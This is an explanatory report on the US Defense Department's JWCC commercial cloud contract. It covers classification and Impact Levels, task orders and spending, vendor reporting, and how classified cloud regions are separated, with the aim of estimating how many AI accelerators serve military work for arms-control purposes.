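# The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract and Military AI Computing in Commercial Cloud Data Centers

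## Classification levels, cloud regions and AI chips

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) is the contract under which the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) buys commercial cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The department chose the four companies in December 2022, and the contract covers everything from public websites to Top Secret intelligence. All four are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers around the world. They also own a large share of the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence, and some of those chips run military workloads. Discussing how many requires some terms from government secrecy rules, the cloud business and AI hardware.

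### Secret, Top Secret and compartments

US officials classify information, and a computer's classification level depends on the information it holds. President Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, still treated that order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026).

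The order sets three classification levels based on the harm an official expects from a leak. Confidential covers "damage" to national security, Secret covers "serious damage," and Top Secret covers "exceptionally grave damage." An official in real doubt between two levels must choose the lower. The CIA's *Executive Order 11652*, a chart of an earlier version of the rules, gives examples of Top Secret material such as vital national defense plans and complex code-breaking systems. A leak of Secret material might badly impair one program.

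The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 703* defines Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) as classified intelligence, about or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analysis, that requires its own formal access control system. SCI is an added restriction on access, not a fourth classification level. Someone with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate approval for each compartment. The common label "Top Secret/SCI" means that both the Top Secret level and SCI controls apply.

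Under the 2009 order, officials may classify the capabilities of installations and infrastructure that relate to national security, which could plausibly include the number of AI chips in a military facility. They may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together the facts reveal something that they do not reveal separately. The total number of military AI chips could therefore be Secret even if each site's count were public.

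### The Pentagon's Impact Levels

The Pentagon has a second scale for cloud computing. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL), based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) has four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Levels 1 and 3 are missing because DISA dropped them from an earlier six-level scheme, as FedScoop reported in *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

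| Level | Data it may hold | An example | Who shares the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or low-sensitivity unclassified data | An Army recruiting page | Anyone the provider sells to, including the public |
| IL4 | Controlled Unclassified Information | A soldier's medical record | Mostly US government bodies and the contractors who support them |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified National Security Systems | Unclassified messages on a system for commanding forces | Federal agencies and contractors working for them |
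| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | A military plan marked Secret | Federal agencies and their contractors, on dedicated infrastructure |
| No Impact Level | Top Secret and Top Secret/SCI | A report that would expose an intelligence source | Outside DISA's scheme |

Controlled Unclassified Information is unclassified material that agencies must protect under a law or government-wide policy. Salesforce, which sells software at this level, gives export-controlled data and health information as examples in *DoD IL4*. A National Security System is, roughly, one that agencies use for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. Such a system can need IL5 even when its data is unclassified.

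The Impact Level scale stops at Secret, so a cloud approved at every Impact Level may still not be approved for Top Secret work. For anything above Secret, DISA refers customers to the intelligence agencies' cloud services, which follow other rules. This limit is easy to miss because contract documents often list Impact Levels alongside classification levels. For instance, Edwards (2026) reported in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* that the planned successor to JWCC runs from Unclassified through Top Secret/SCI and also covers "Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6".

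DISA reuses and adds to security assessments from FedRAMP, a civilian program. FedRAMP had its own "impact levels" (Low, Moderate and High) until 2026, when it replaced them with classes A to D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). These classes are different from the Pentagon's Impact Levels.

The last column of the table matters most for counting chips. At IL2 the Pentagon is one customer among many, so there is no separate set of military machines to count. At IL6 DISA requires the provider to dedicate the entire infrastructure and keep it separate from the rest of its business, so a distinct stock of hardware exists, at least in principle. IL4 and IL5 fall in between, because government customers share machines with each other and, in some IL4 services, with companies.

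### How a commercial cloud is organised

DISA uses the standard definition of cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of servers, storage and other resources that a customer can take up and give back quickly. The definition excludes hardware that an organisation assembles for its own use. A supercomputer that the Air Force buys and runs for itself is therefore not cloud, and a complete total for military computing would have to add such machines to the capacity at hyperscalers. Federal policy has for years encouraged agencies to replace their own servers with commercially managed ones, including through the Cloud First initiative, according to WTOP's *The cloud revolution* (2026).

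AI chips are installed in servers, and Nvidia's standard server for its H100 chip holds eight. Several servers share a rack, which is a cabinet with common power and network connections. A data center is a building full of racks, plus the cooling and backup power that keep them running. A campus is a site where a company has several data centers, which may share power lines, staff and fiber.

A region is a group of data centers in one part of the world that a cloud provider offers to customers under a single name. The buildings are usually far enough apart that a fire or power failure in one does not stop the others. A region can span several campuses, and a provider could in principle put buildings from two regions on the same campus. A classified region handles only Secret or Top Secret work and has no connection to the provider's public network.

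Companies announce cloud regions and satellites photograph campuses, but an arms control inspector would want to count chips. Government records do not connect these units, because DISA grants its approval (a "provisional authorization") to a particular cloud service, never to a building. The list of approved services therefore does not show where they run.

### Renting a computer without owning one

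Suppose an Army program manager wants to run an image-recognition model on Secret photographs. She picks a service that already has DISA's provisional authorization at IL6. Her authorizing official then weighs the remaining risk and grants an authority to operate. After that, she rents computing much as a start-up would. She requests, for example, a server with eight AI chips, the provider's software finds a free one, and charges accrue until she releases it. The server then becomes available to the next customer in that region.

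DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) divides security work between the cloud provider and the customer according to which of three types of service the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the provider secures the physical machines, the storage and the software that divides one machine among several users, while the customer secures the operating system and everything above it. With platform as a service, the provider also supplies an operating system and tools, and the customer brings the application. With software as a service, the customer rents a finished program and is responsible mainly for its own data, users and settings.

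A military customer owns no hardware at any of the three classification levels. Her bill may show hours and dollars, and it can double without anyone installing a new chip. DISA wants her to be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the Pentagon side controls. A full account of military AI computing would need both the provider's knowledge of how many chips it has installed and the customer's knowledge of what they are used for.

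### Accelerators, training and inference

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Amazon and Google have their own, Trainium and the TPU. It is not always clear which chips qualify. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled a dataset of about 500 large systems, started from an existing list of AI hardware and checked unlisted chips for four features: support for the short number formats common in AI, dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, very fast memory, and a record of having trained a notable model. The general-purpose processors in most cloud servers would not qualify. A classified region also needs many of those processors for databases and email, so its size alone is a poor measure of its AI capacity.

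Accelerators do two kinds of work. Training creates a model: the chips run enormous numbers of examples through the network, measure the errors and adjust billions of internal values, over and over, for weeks or months. Because the chips must constantly exchange results, a large training run favours one place with very fast internal links, and Pilz and colleagues accordingly define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus. (They also expect that shortages of power may push companies to spread training runs across several sites.)

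Inference is the use of a finished model. A user sends a question or an image, and the chips compute an answer without changing the model's internal values. One request may need a single chip or a few servers, so inference can easily be spread over many small sites.

The same accelerators can usually either train AI models or run them, and an operator can switch between the two without changing the hardware. A count of the chips in a Secret region therefore shows what their owner could do with them, but not whether they are training a new model or answering analysts' questions.

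### Chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts

Chip counts alone are a misleading measure of computing power because chips improve so fast. Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019 in the data of Pilz and colleagues, had 27,648 accelerators. xAI's Colossus, which led in March 2025, had 200,000. Colossus had about seven times as many chips as Summit but more than fifty times the computing performance.

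Analysts get round this by converting everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power:

H100-equivalents = total operations per second ÷ operations per second of one H100

To convert a system's advertised maximum speed into H100-equivalents, divide it by about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the speed of one H100 for calculations with 16-bit numbers. The Colossus figures give the same value per chip, with 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second across 200,000 chips. Probably about three quarters of those chips are H100s and the rest are H200s, which are closely related. By this measure, Summit's 27,648 chips equal fewer than 4,000 H100s. The unit relies on advertised speeds that real work seldom reaches, and it ignores differences in memory and networking. A chip's rating also depends on which number format the analyst picks.

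Outsiders often don't know how many chips a data center has or which type, but they may know its electrical power from permits, utility filings or the size of the cooling plant. They can then estimate its computing capacity using a rule of thumb of about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The H100 itself draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add to that. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use this ratio in *How to Catch a GPU*, where they treat a 10-megawatt facility as having about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

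A 10-megawatt site can power 10,000 H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each. If they were all actual H100s, they would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the site's footprint at roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, 30 times as much power.

The one-kilowatt rule is rough. Colossus has 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate a 10-megawatt site would hold only about 6,700 chips. But Pilz and colleagues found that leading systems delivered 1.34 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. If that pace continued, 10 megawatts would support about 8,900 H100-equivalents in systems one year newer than Colossus, and about 12,000 in systems two years newer. One kilowatt is therefore a fair middle value for recent equipment, but it overestimates how many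 chips a site full of H100s could hold.

The power figure can cause a larger error. Ten megawatts is the building's maximum capacity, and half the building may be empty or full of ordinary servers. In either case, the conversion will overcount accelerators by thousands.

### Why anyone would count military chips

The interest in counting AI chips comes from proposals for international agreements to limit the development of the most powerful AI. No such treaty is in force. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they largely depend on controlling the hardware, which requires knowing where the accelerators are. The thresholds can be very low. One proposal would monitor anything above 16 H100s, the contents of two servers, and an unexamined 10-megawatt military site would exceed that threshold more than 600 times over. Using public information, the research group Epoch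 AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. But in a rented cloud, knowing who owns a chip does not identify who uses it. A bank or the Air Force may be using a chip that Microsoft owns.

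## The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract and its task orders

The Pentagon first tried to buy a department-wide cloud from a single company. Microsoft won the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, in October 2019. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to the company had tainted the decision. A federal court froze work on the contract in February 2020, and the case was still pending when the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. Officials said the department's needs had changed, though the prospect of more years in court probably mattered too.

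Awarding JEDI to a single company for a decade gave every losing bidder a strong reason to sue, and it would have tied the Pentagon to one company's technology and prices. Its replacement, JWCC, took what HSToday, a homeland security news site, called a multi-cloud approach, in which one customer buys from several providers. The Pentagon announced its plans for JWCC the same month it dropped JEDI. Reaching an award then took 17 months, according to the Department of Defense. Demarest (2022) reported in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor* that the four companies appeared in the Pentagon's published list of contracts on December 7, 2022.

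### Four contracts under one ceiling

JWCC consists of parallel contracts, one for each company. A redacted version of Amazon's is public as Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022). The agency, an administrative arm of the Pentagon, signed the contract and handed its management to DISA in January 2023.

The document is a framework contract, which procurement officials call "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity". It fixes the rules and prices, but the Pentagon promised Amazon only one order, worth at least $100,000, over the contract's life. Any further spending depends on task orders, the specific purchases that commit money. HSToday noted that the Pentagon committed no funds on the day of the award.

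The four companies share a single $9 billion ceiling, so an order to any of them uses up some of the same $9 billion. The first page of Amazon's contract lists this figure as the "total award amount", and the other three contracts have the same ceiling, but the four do not add up to $36 billion. One company could in principle receive nearly all of the $9 billion, because a single task order may be as large as the ceiling.

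The base period ran from December 8, 2022 to December 7, 2025. The Pentagon alone decides whether to use the two option years that follow. It evidently used the first, because the Navy placed orders in June 2026, which it could not have done under an expired contract. The second option year would run from December 8, 2026 to December 7, 2027. Orders can continue for up to a year after the contract ends (slightly longer with an extension), so work that a military office buys in late 2027 could continue until December 2028.

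The contract has a separate line item for each classification level. The unclassified line covers Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5, and the Secret line covers Impact Level 6. The Top Secret line also covers sensitive compartmented information (SCI) and special access programs, which restrict access even more tightly to named people. Each line has a companion line for training, help desks and advice. Amazon must bill against the correct line, so the Pentagon's payment records already divide the spending by classification level.

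DISA's plan for checking the vendors' performance, first released in November 2021 and updated in September 2022, includes delivery deadlines and quotes the vendors' detailed duties from the draft work statement. Each company was to offer unclassified services immediately, Secret services within 60 days of the award and Top Secret services within 180 days, or by early June 2023. Within 18 months, it was to have at least three data centers at every classification level. A company that missed its schedule risked losing the right to compete for orders at any level until it caught up.

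The draft work statement already called for AI tools that military staff could use to label data and "train and develop models" at every classification level. It also called for "commercial parity", meaning that whatever a company sells to the public, now or later, should be available to the Pentagon at every level. A vendor could ask for exceptions to some requirements. Neither rule sets a quantity, so a company could meet the AI requirement with a handful of accelerators or with thousands.

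JWCC removes some of a cloud company's usual powers. If a vendor believes the Pentagon has broken the terms of use, it may not slow down or remotely disable the Pentagon's services in response. It has to keep the service running while the dispute goes through the legal process for government contracts. The Pentagon also rejects, as too vague, any commercial term that forbids using a service "in any manner which could cause serious bodily injury to any person".

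### From a request to a bill

The Army program manager who wants to run an image-recognition model on Secret photographs can begin with DAPPS. DISA's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) Contract Awarded* describes it as a web tool that collects customers' requirements and prepares the acquisition documents. The vendors must also supply price calculators for each classification level, so she can estimate the cost before asking for money.

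She cannot place the order, because only a Pentagon contracting officer, an official with legal authority to commit government funds, can do so. She can ask DISA's contracting office or use one of the Army's own. Under this "decentralised ordering", any contracting office in the department can buy through JWCC without going through a central desk. An Army office that orders for itself adds a 1% fee, which the vendor later passes on to DISA. The vendor must reject an order that omits the fee. The Army's officer can negotiate the details of the order but not the terms of JWCC.

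All four companies normally get a chance to compete for each task order. Federal rules allow exceptions, for instance when the need is urgent or only one supplier can do the job. The second exception could matter a good deal for AI, because only one company may have the right model or chip approved for Secret work.

Suppose Amazon wins. The contracting officer issues a task order with a limit of, say, $1 million on the Secret line. Amazon opens an account in its Secret cloud, and the program manager starts and stops servers as she needs them. Each month Amazon multiplies the amount she used by a fixed unit price and sends an invoice. That price may not exceed the price in the JWCC catalog, which may not exceed Amazon's public price. If the price has fallen since the order was signed, the Army pays the lower price.

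Suppose, too, that an eight-chip server costs $50 an hour (an invented price). A thousand hours cost $50,000, and DISA receives $500 in fees. When the bill reaches $750,000, or 75% of the limit, Amazon must warn the contracting officer in writing and forecast the next 30 days of use. It must stop work before the bill passes $1 million. When the order ends, the Army takes back any unspent money and has up to 30 days to retrieve its data. Amazon then destroys any data that remains.

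At $50 an hour, $1 million buys 20,000 server-hours. That could be one server running for more than two years, or 100 servers running for a little over eight days. Estimating the number of chips from spending therefore requires assumptions about prices and use.

Large commercial customers often reserve cloud capacity for a year or more in exchange for a discount. JWCC's standard terms exclude these reservations from the catalog, though the Pentagon may consider them later in individual task orders. It will not accept a commitment that could outlast the task order. A company that installs accelerators in a classified region under these terms therefore bears the risk that nobody will rent them.

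### How much the Pentagon has ordered

DISA placed the first orders in March 2023, one with each company and each worth up to $3.8 million, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*. Together they came to about $15 million, less than 0.2% of the program's $9 billion ceiling. Totals that officials gave later show much faster growth.

| Date of the figure | Total value of orders | Share of the $9 billion ceiling |
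|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Over $200 million | Just over 2% |
| August 2024 | Nearly $1 billion | About 11% |
| 2025 | $2.7 billion | 30% |
| Latest figure | Over $3.9 billion | Over 43% |

The figures are cumulative totals since the contract began, not annual spending. Orders grew by roughly $800 million between the first and second dates and by about $1.7 billion between the second and third. The pace after that is harder to judge because it is unclear whether the latest figure stops at the end of fiscal year 2025 (September 2025) or includes orders from fiscal 2026.

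Even a total with a clear date would overstate the Pentagon's use of cloud services. An order's value is usually a limit, and the customer may use less. Some orders also run for several years, so part of the money counted in 2025 may pay for computing in 2027 or 2028. The Pentagon may order up to $9 billion in services and has ordered at least $3.9 billion. The vendors have billed a smaller, unpublished amount.

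George Lamb, a cloud official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, said about 50% of the $2.7 billion in orders was for unclassified services, 30% for classified and 10% for Top Secret. If "classified" here means Secret, as seems likely, that is about $1.35 billion for unclassified services, $810 million for Secret and $270 million for Top Secret.

The percentages add up to only 90%, leaving out $270 million, as much as the whole Top Secret share. The gap may come from loose rounding in a spoken answer, or from orders that span several levels and fit in no single category. Secret and Top Secret orders together total between about $1.1 billion and $1.35 billion, depending on how much of the missing amount is classified. The 30% could also be read, less naturally, as already including Top Secret, which would lower the classified total to about $810 million and leave a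 fifth of the orders unexplained.

These sums can't be treated as AI spending, because a Secret order may pay for file storage, a personnel database or a consultant's time. Lamb's breakdown does not separate those costs from spending on accelerators.

### Orders by the Navy, Air Force and Army

The Navy placed an order in December 2025, the month the base period ended, and a larger set followed. Smith (2026), in *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*, reported in June 2026 that the Navy's Neptune Cloud Management Office, which arranges cloud services for Navy and Marine Corps programs, had awarded task orders to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

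Ordering from all four companies at once suits a large organisation. Neptune can probably keep an open account with each and let individual programs use whichever they need. A single order may therefore pay for dozens of unrelated systems, and an outsider cannot tell from its title whether any of them uses AI.

The Air Force and the Army each have a shared platform, Cloud One and cARMY respectively, that runs on commercial clouds and hosts many programs. Their contracting offices may order through JWCC for either a shared platform or a single program. Vendors must name the department behind each order placed by an office outside DISA, so DISA can work out how much each service has bought, but there seems to be no public breakdown.

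### What is public about Secret and Top Secret orders

The released copy of Amazon's contract gives a fair idea of where the Pentagon draws the line on secrecy. A reader can see the line items for Secret and Top Secret work, the shared ceiling, the ordering rules and most of the clauses. The censor removed various amounts under the exemption for confidential business information. The list of attachments is missing too, under a law that protects companies' bids. Other passages name several of those attachments, including the work statement, the cybersecurity plan and the price catalog. (The redaction did not achieve much for the work statement, since DISA's surveillance plan quotes long stretches of a draft.)

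An order for classified work can be harder to trace than the contract it was placed under. Federal agencies report most purchases to a public spending database, but the rules exempt a purchase when the required data would itself be classified, so a missing entry is weak evidence that no order exists. Other orders may appear with a company's name, a maximum value and an end date, but readers can learn little from these about what the customer is running.

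Lamb's rough percentages are the best public figures for Secret and Top Secret orders as a group. They don't include the number of orders, the services bought or how the orders were divided among the four companies, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether the roughly $270 million of Top Secret orders went mainly to one vendor or to all four.

### The monthly count of processors

The Pentagon itself should know far more than this, because JWCC obliges the vendors to report to it regularly. The most important document for counting chips is the monthly progress report on the whole contract. The surveillance plan lists what each company's report should contain:

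- every task order the company has received, with its value and the money spent so far
- the number of physical processor cores in use, whether in ordinary processors, GPUs or other types
- the number of physical cores free for future use, in total and by availability zone (a part of a region with its own power and network)
- the Pentagon's use as a percentage of the company's total use and capacity, commercial customers included

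The company should break these figures down by service and by contract line item. The line items follow classification levels, so the report would show how much hardware the Pentagon is using for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. It should also include idle machines, which never appear on a bill.

However, a single chip contains many cores. An ordinary server processor has dozens, while an H100 has 132 large processing blocks containing a total of 16,896 small units that Nvidia calls CUDA cores. Depending on how a vendor defines a core, it could report one server with eight H100s as 1,056 cores or as 135,168. The requirement also does not clearly include separate totals for GPUs and ordinary processors. A reader who wanted the number of accelerators would need each vendor's definition of a core and a list of its hardware models.

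The actual reports may not follow the plan closely. DISA finished this version of the plan three months before the award, and the text still shows traces of editing. The signed contract requires a monthly progress report but does not describe its contents. DISA planned to check a random sample of the processor figures each month, but whether it does is not public. Parts of the report may be classified, since vendors must assess the usage figures and mark each portion accordingly.

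### Catalogs, inventories and the people who see them

Several other records would help to fill in the picture.

| Record | Main contents | Frequency | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report on the contract | Orders, spending, processor cores in use and free | Monthly | DISA's JWCC office |
| Progress report on a task order | Work under that order, including portable devices ordered | Monthly | The ordering office and DISA |
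| Report on orders from outside DISA | Customer department, order value, payments and fees | Quarterly | DISA's finance and contracting staff |
| Catalog change report | Services, prices and approved classification levels | When the catalog changes | The JWCC contracting officer |
| Government property report | Make, model and serial number of each item | At least yearly | The Pentagon officials who oversee the order or its property |

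The JWCC catalog lists every service that a company may sell under the contract, with its price and the levels at which the Pentagon has approved it. If a company adds a server with a new accelerator to its Secret catalog, the entry shows that the company offers the chip there, but not how many it has installed. Only Pentagon users can view the catalog. However, the Pentagon rejects any term that would make unit prices confidential and leaves their release to the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request government records. A request for prices might therefore succeed.

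The property report identifies individual machines by serial number, as an arms inspector would want, but it covers only government property in the vendor's hands. Under JWCC, the vendor must keep ownership of the cloud infrastructure or some other legal right to it, so the accelerators that the military rents do not belong in this inventory. Amazon presumably has its own list of every server it operates, but the released contract does not clearly require it to hand that list over.

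The Pentagon tracks portable equipment more closely. The vendors also rent out "tactical edge" devices, which are computers that can run cloud software on a ship or at a remote base without a network connection. The vendors have to report how many of these devices customers have ordered and how many have been lost, destroyed or broken.

All of these records go to the Pentagon. Its outside advisers may see some of the companies' confidential information if they first accept secrecy rules. The companies may not give data about the Pentagon's use of their services to third parties, except approved subcontractors who need it. Amazon would therefore need the Pentagon's agreement to give its monthly usage figures to an international inspector.

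The records also show more about how much computing the Pentagon used than about why, so a company may know that its accelerators ran all month but not what they were used for. A vendor that compiles usage figures is not allowed to monitor or collect the content of the Pentagon's work, and it has no right to audit how the Pentagon uses its software. It can ask the government to audit itself and share the results.

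### The right to inspect

In its surveillance plan, DISA reserved the right to inspect any facility that hosts JWCC work, including unclassified, Secret and Top Secret data centers. It may also check performance at a vendor's or subcontractor's premises. Vendors must provide tools that show where a service physically runs and how it is separated from others, and DISA can visit the site to verify this. Government auditors may examine a company's books for orders that came from outside DISA.

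The customer uses these inspections to check that it is getting what it paid for. Under the plan, inspectors check that a company has enough data centers, that they are far enough apart and that the security rules are met. The plan does not include counting accelerators, though an inspector with the right clearance inside a Secret server hall could presumably count them or ask for the equipment list. The main obstacle for an outside body is access, because even the schedule of DISA's checks is Controlled Unclassified Information, open only to authorised government staff.

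### The intelligence agencies' own contract

The US government also buys Top Secret computing from these companies through Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), a separate framework contract that the CIA runs for the intelligence agencies. In November 2020 the CIA chose the four JWCC companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) and IBM for C2E. The contract can run for up to 15 years, and the press has put its potential value in the tens of billions of dollars. It followed a 2013 contract under which Amazon alone built a cloud for the agencies.

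The two contracts have different managers and different customers. DISA manages JWCC for the Pentagon, and under its surveillance plan the intelligence community does not count as part of the department for the purpose of viewing the JWCC catalog. In practice, the two contracts overlap. The National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and several other intelligence agencies belong to the Pentagon, and JWCC's Top Secret line covers SCI, which is intelligence material by definition. A military intelligence office could plausibly buy similar services through either contract.

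The JWCC order totals therefore leave out an unknown amount of military computing. A full figure would also include the military part of C2E and any other cloud contracts that Pentagon agencies hold, without counting the same machines twice.

Double counting is possible because the two groups of customers can share buildings. If a secure facility that supports classified JWCC work also supports another agency's classified systems, the security authorities on both sides must sign a co-use agreement, with DISA among the signatories. With approval, a vendor may also let customers from outside the Pentagon use classified JWCC hardware. A count of the Top Secret accelerators in a building may therefore include chips that serve the CIA. DISA could at least identify the affected buildings from the co-use agreements.

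### The successor

DISA began planning a replacement well before the base period ended. In August 2024, its director said work on "JWCC Next" was at an early stage, and the agency already wanted more vendors and faster contracting (Albon, 2024, *DISA eyes more vendors, faster contracts for joint cloud successor*). At a 2026 conference, DISA officials presented the revised project as the Unified Cloud Marketplace (UCM), according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The marketplace has a core contract for the hyperscalers' own services and a separate part for other companies' products.

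The core contract, JWCC UCM Core, has a ceiling of $21.6 billion. It would run for five years with one option for five more, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). MeriTalk, which covers government technology, dated the solicitation notice to September 8, 2026. Offers were due by noon on October 6. Wakeman's *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (2026) reported in August that DISA plans to award contracts to several companies and hopes to have more than the current four. No award appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

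The new ceiling averages $2.16 billion a year over ten years, only 20% more than the $1.8 billion a year under JWCC's ceiling of $9 billion over five. Inflation alone could largely offset that increase over such a period. The ceiling is also a poor forecast of what the Pentagon will buy, since it had ordered less than half of the JWCC ceiling at the latest count.

The two contracts will probably overlap. The Pentagon can keep ordering under JWCC until December 2027 if it uses the second option year, and those orders can run into late 2028. If DISA awards the new contract in 2027, the same company could serve the same military customer under both for a year or more, perhaps from the same servers. Anyone adding up the monthly reports from both contracts would have to avoid counting the same machines twice.

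## What makes a cloud region classified

The Secret and Top Secret lines in the JWCC contract pay for computing in classified regions. The machines there are mostly ordinary, and DISA expects a company's IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of its commercial one. A region is classified because the company separates it from the rest of its business. The region has its own secure rooms, servers and network. Its administrators are cleared, the company cannot use its encryption keys, and new software enters through a controlled route.

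Different agencies approve different parts of a classified cloud region. At the Secret level, DISA authorises the cloud service. If the site is not on a military base, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors that hold classified material, approves the facility and the staff's clearances. Above Secret, the main rules are intelligence directives ICD 503, on approving computer systems, and ICD 705, on secure rooms.

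| What is separate | IL5 | IL6 (Secret) | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or room | Ordinary data center with strong physical security | Facility approved for Secret material | Facility approved for Top Secret material |
| Servers | Apart from customers outside the federal government (rule under review) | Only for classified government work | Only for classified government work |
| Network | Private link to the Pentagon's unclassified network | Secret network | Top Secret network |
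| Administrators | US citizens, permanent residents and a few others | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance | US citizens with a Top Secret clearance and approval for any compartment |

For SCI, the facility must be a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building that meets the intelligence agencies' standards for locks, walls, alarms and soundproofing.

### Rooms and servers

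For information below Secret, DISA does not consider the room when it judges whether a cloud is separate enough, so an IL5 server can be in the same data hall as a bank's servers. At IL6, which covers Secret information, the government must have approved the room for information at least as sensitive as what the servers hold.

An approved space can be much smaller than a building. DISA lets some Pentagon-only clouds in commercial data centers count as "virtually on-premises", as if they were on a military base. The equipment needs its own room or cage, or at least locked cabinets with sides that nobody can remove. An automated door system must log everyone who enters or leaves, and the building's owner must monitor the space with cameras and an intrusion alarm. IL6 clouds can use this arrangement, though DISA may require more physical controls for classified systems. A Secret enclave could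 therefore be one room in a building full of commercial servers, and a satellite image would not reveal it.

Inside the room, customers can share machines through logical separation. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual ones and gives each customer its own. DISA warns that a flaw in the hypervisor could let one customer read another's data, and that the provider's own administrators might find a way in. Police who seize one customer's data from a shared disk might also take the Pentagon's.

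At IL4, DISA accepts logical separation if the provider can show that it is strong. Its 2025 guide is inconsistent about IL5. One passage allows logical separation from other unclassified customers at levels 2, 4 and 5, but the detailed IL5 rules require physical separation from everyone outside the federal government. According to a note in the guide, the IL5 rules are under review in coordination with the National Security Agency. The outcome affects any attempt to count chips, because about half of JWCC orders by value are for unclassified work. If logical separation is enough, some of that work may run on servers that are not permanently assigned to government use.

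IL6 requires physical separation between government customers and outsiders, but only logical separation among government customers. An Army program and the State Department can therefore run Secret work on the same server at the same time. Even a region that handles only Secret work may have no distinct set of military machines.

### Networks

The Pentagon's main networks are NIPRNet, for unclassified work, and SIPRNet, for Secret work. To connect an IL5 cloud to NIPRNet, technicians typically run a short fiber cable between a Pentagon router and the company's router in a shared telecommunications building. Traffic then passes through a Pentagon security checkpoint. The company's cloud usually also has an internet connection for its other customers, so DISA requires proof that nobody can use it to get into NIPRNet from the internet. The network from which the company manages an IL5 cloud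 may also connect to the internet and extend around the world.

An IL6 cloud has to be a closed part of SIPRNet. Its administrators work from the Secret side, either on site or from another Secret facility, and cannot manage it from the company's ordinary office network. Top Secret clouds have a similar connection to JWICS, the intelligence agencies' network.

People often call such regions "air-gapped", meaning that ordinary traffic has no path in or out. The regions still need outside connections, because their data centers must link to each other and users must reach them from bases across the country. DISA allows the Secret network to reach a commercial site over a telephone company's fiber if the traffic is encrypted with algorithms approved by the National Security Agency, so encrypted Secret traffic may share a cable with other traffic. Officials with special travel kits can even reach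 SIPRNet over the internet, through approved gateways.

### Encryption

The option for military customers to hold their own encryption keys applies at every Impact Level. DISA lets them keep the keys on Pentagon equipment, rent a dedicated key-storage device from the cloud company, or use a key service that the National Security Agency has evaluated. (An evaluation takes at least three months.)

A customer with sole control of the encryption keys can make data unreadable by deleting the keys, without the company's help. This is useful after a "spill", when someone puts classified data on a system not approved for it. Technicians in an ordinary office would wipe or destroy the affected disk, but in a cloud, copies may be spread over many disks that other customers are using. Deleting the key makes every copy unreadable at once. It also lets the Pentagon clean up without revealing to the company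 what was there.

Encryption protects data less while it is in use. A processor normally has to decrypt data to compute with it, so an image-recognition model and the photographs it analyses are unencrypted in the server's memory. Some recent accelerators can protect their memory as well, but DISA still requires dedicated hardware for Secret work.

### Administrators

People who run a cloud may be able to access the data on it, so the checks on them get stricter as the impact level rises. DISA allows foreign staff at IL2 but excludes them at IL5, where administrators who can access customer data also need a deeper background investigation than those who cannot. At IL6, staff need at least the investigation required for a Secret clearance. Staff whose work could affect the whole government need a Tier 5 investigation, which is normally required for Top Secret.

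Administrators of a Secret cloud need a higher, Tier 5 investigation if the cloud shares a space where unescorted entry requires one. Cleaners and repair workers need an escort or at least the Secret-level investigation. The company must have a facility clearance or show that it can get one, and its top managers must be cleared too. It also needs at least five employees with a Tier 5 investigation who can attend higher-level meetings with the government.

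These rules could make staff a bottleneck. A company can get more servers in months, but its engineers need clearances before they can work on a Secret system.

### How software and data get in

Cloud companies change their software constantly, and a commercial region can download each update. A classified region needs another route. The details differ by company and are partly secret, but the usual process runs roughly like this:

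1. Engineers write and test the update on the unclassified side and add a digital signature, which allows others to detect any later change.
2. Cleared staff carry it across on a disc or drive, or send it through a cross-domain system, a guarded connection between networks at different levels. Some of these systems use a data diode, with a light source on the unclassified side and only a sensor on the classified side, so that nothing can travel back.
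3. Software inside the region checks the signature and scans for malicious code.
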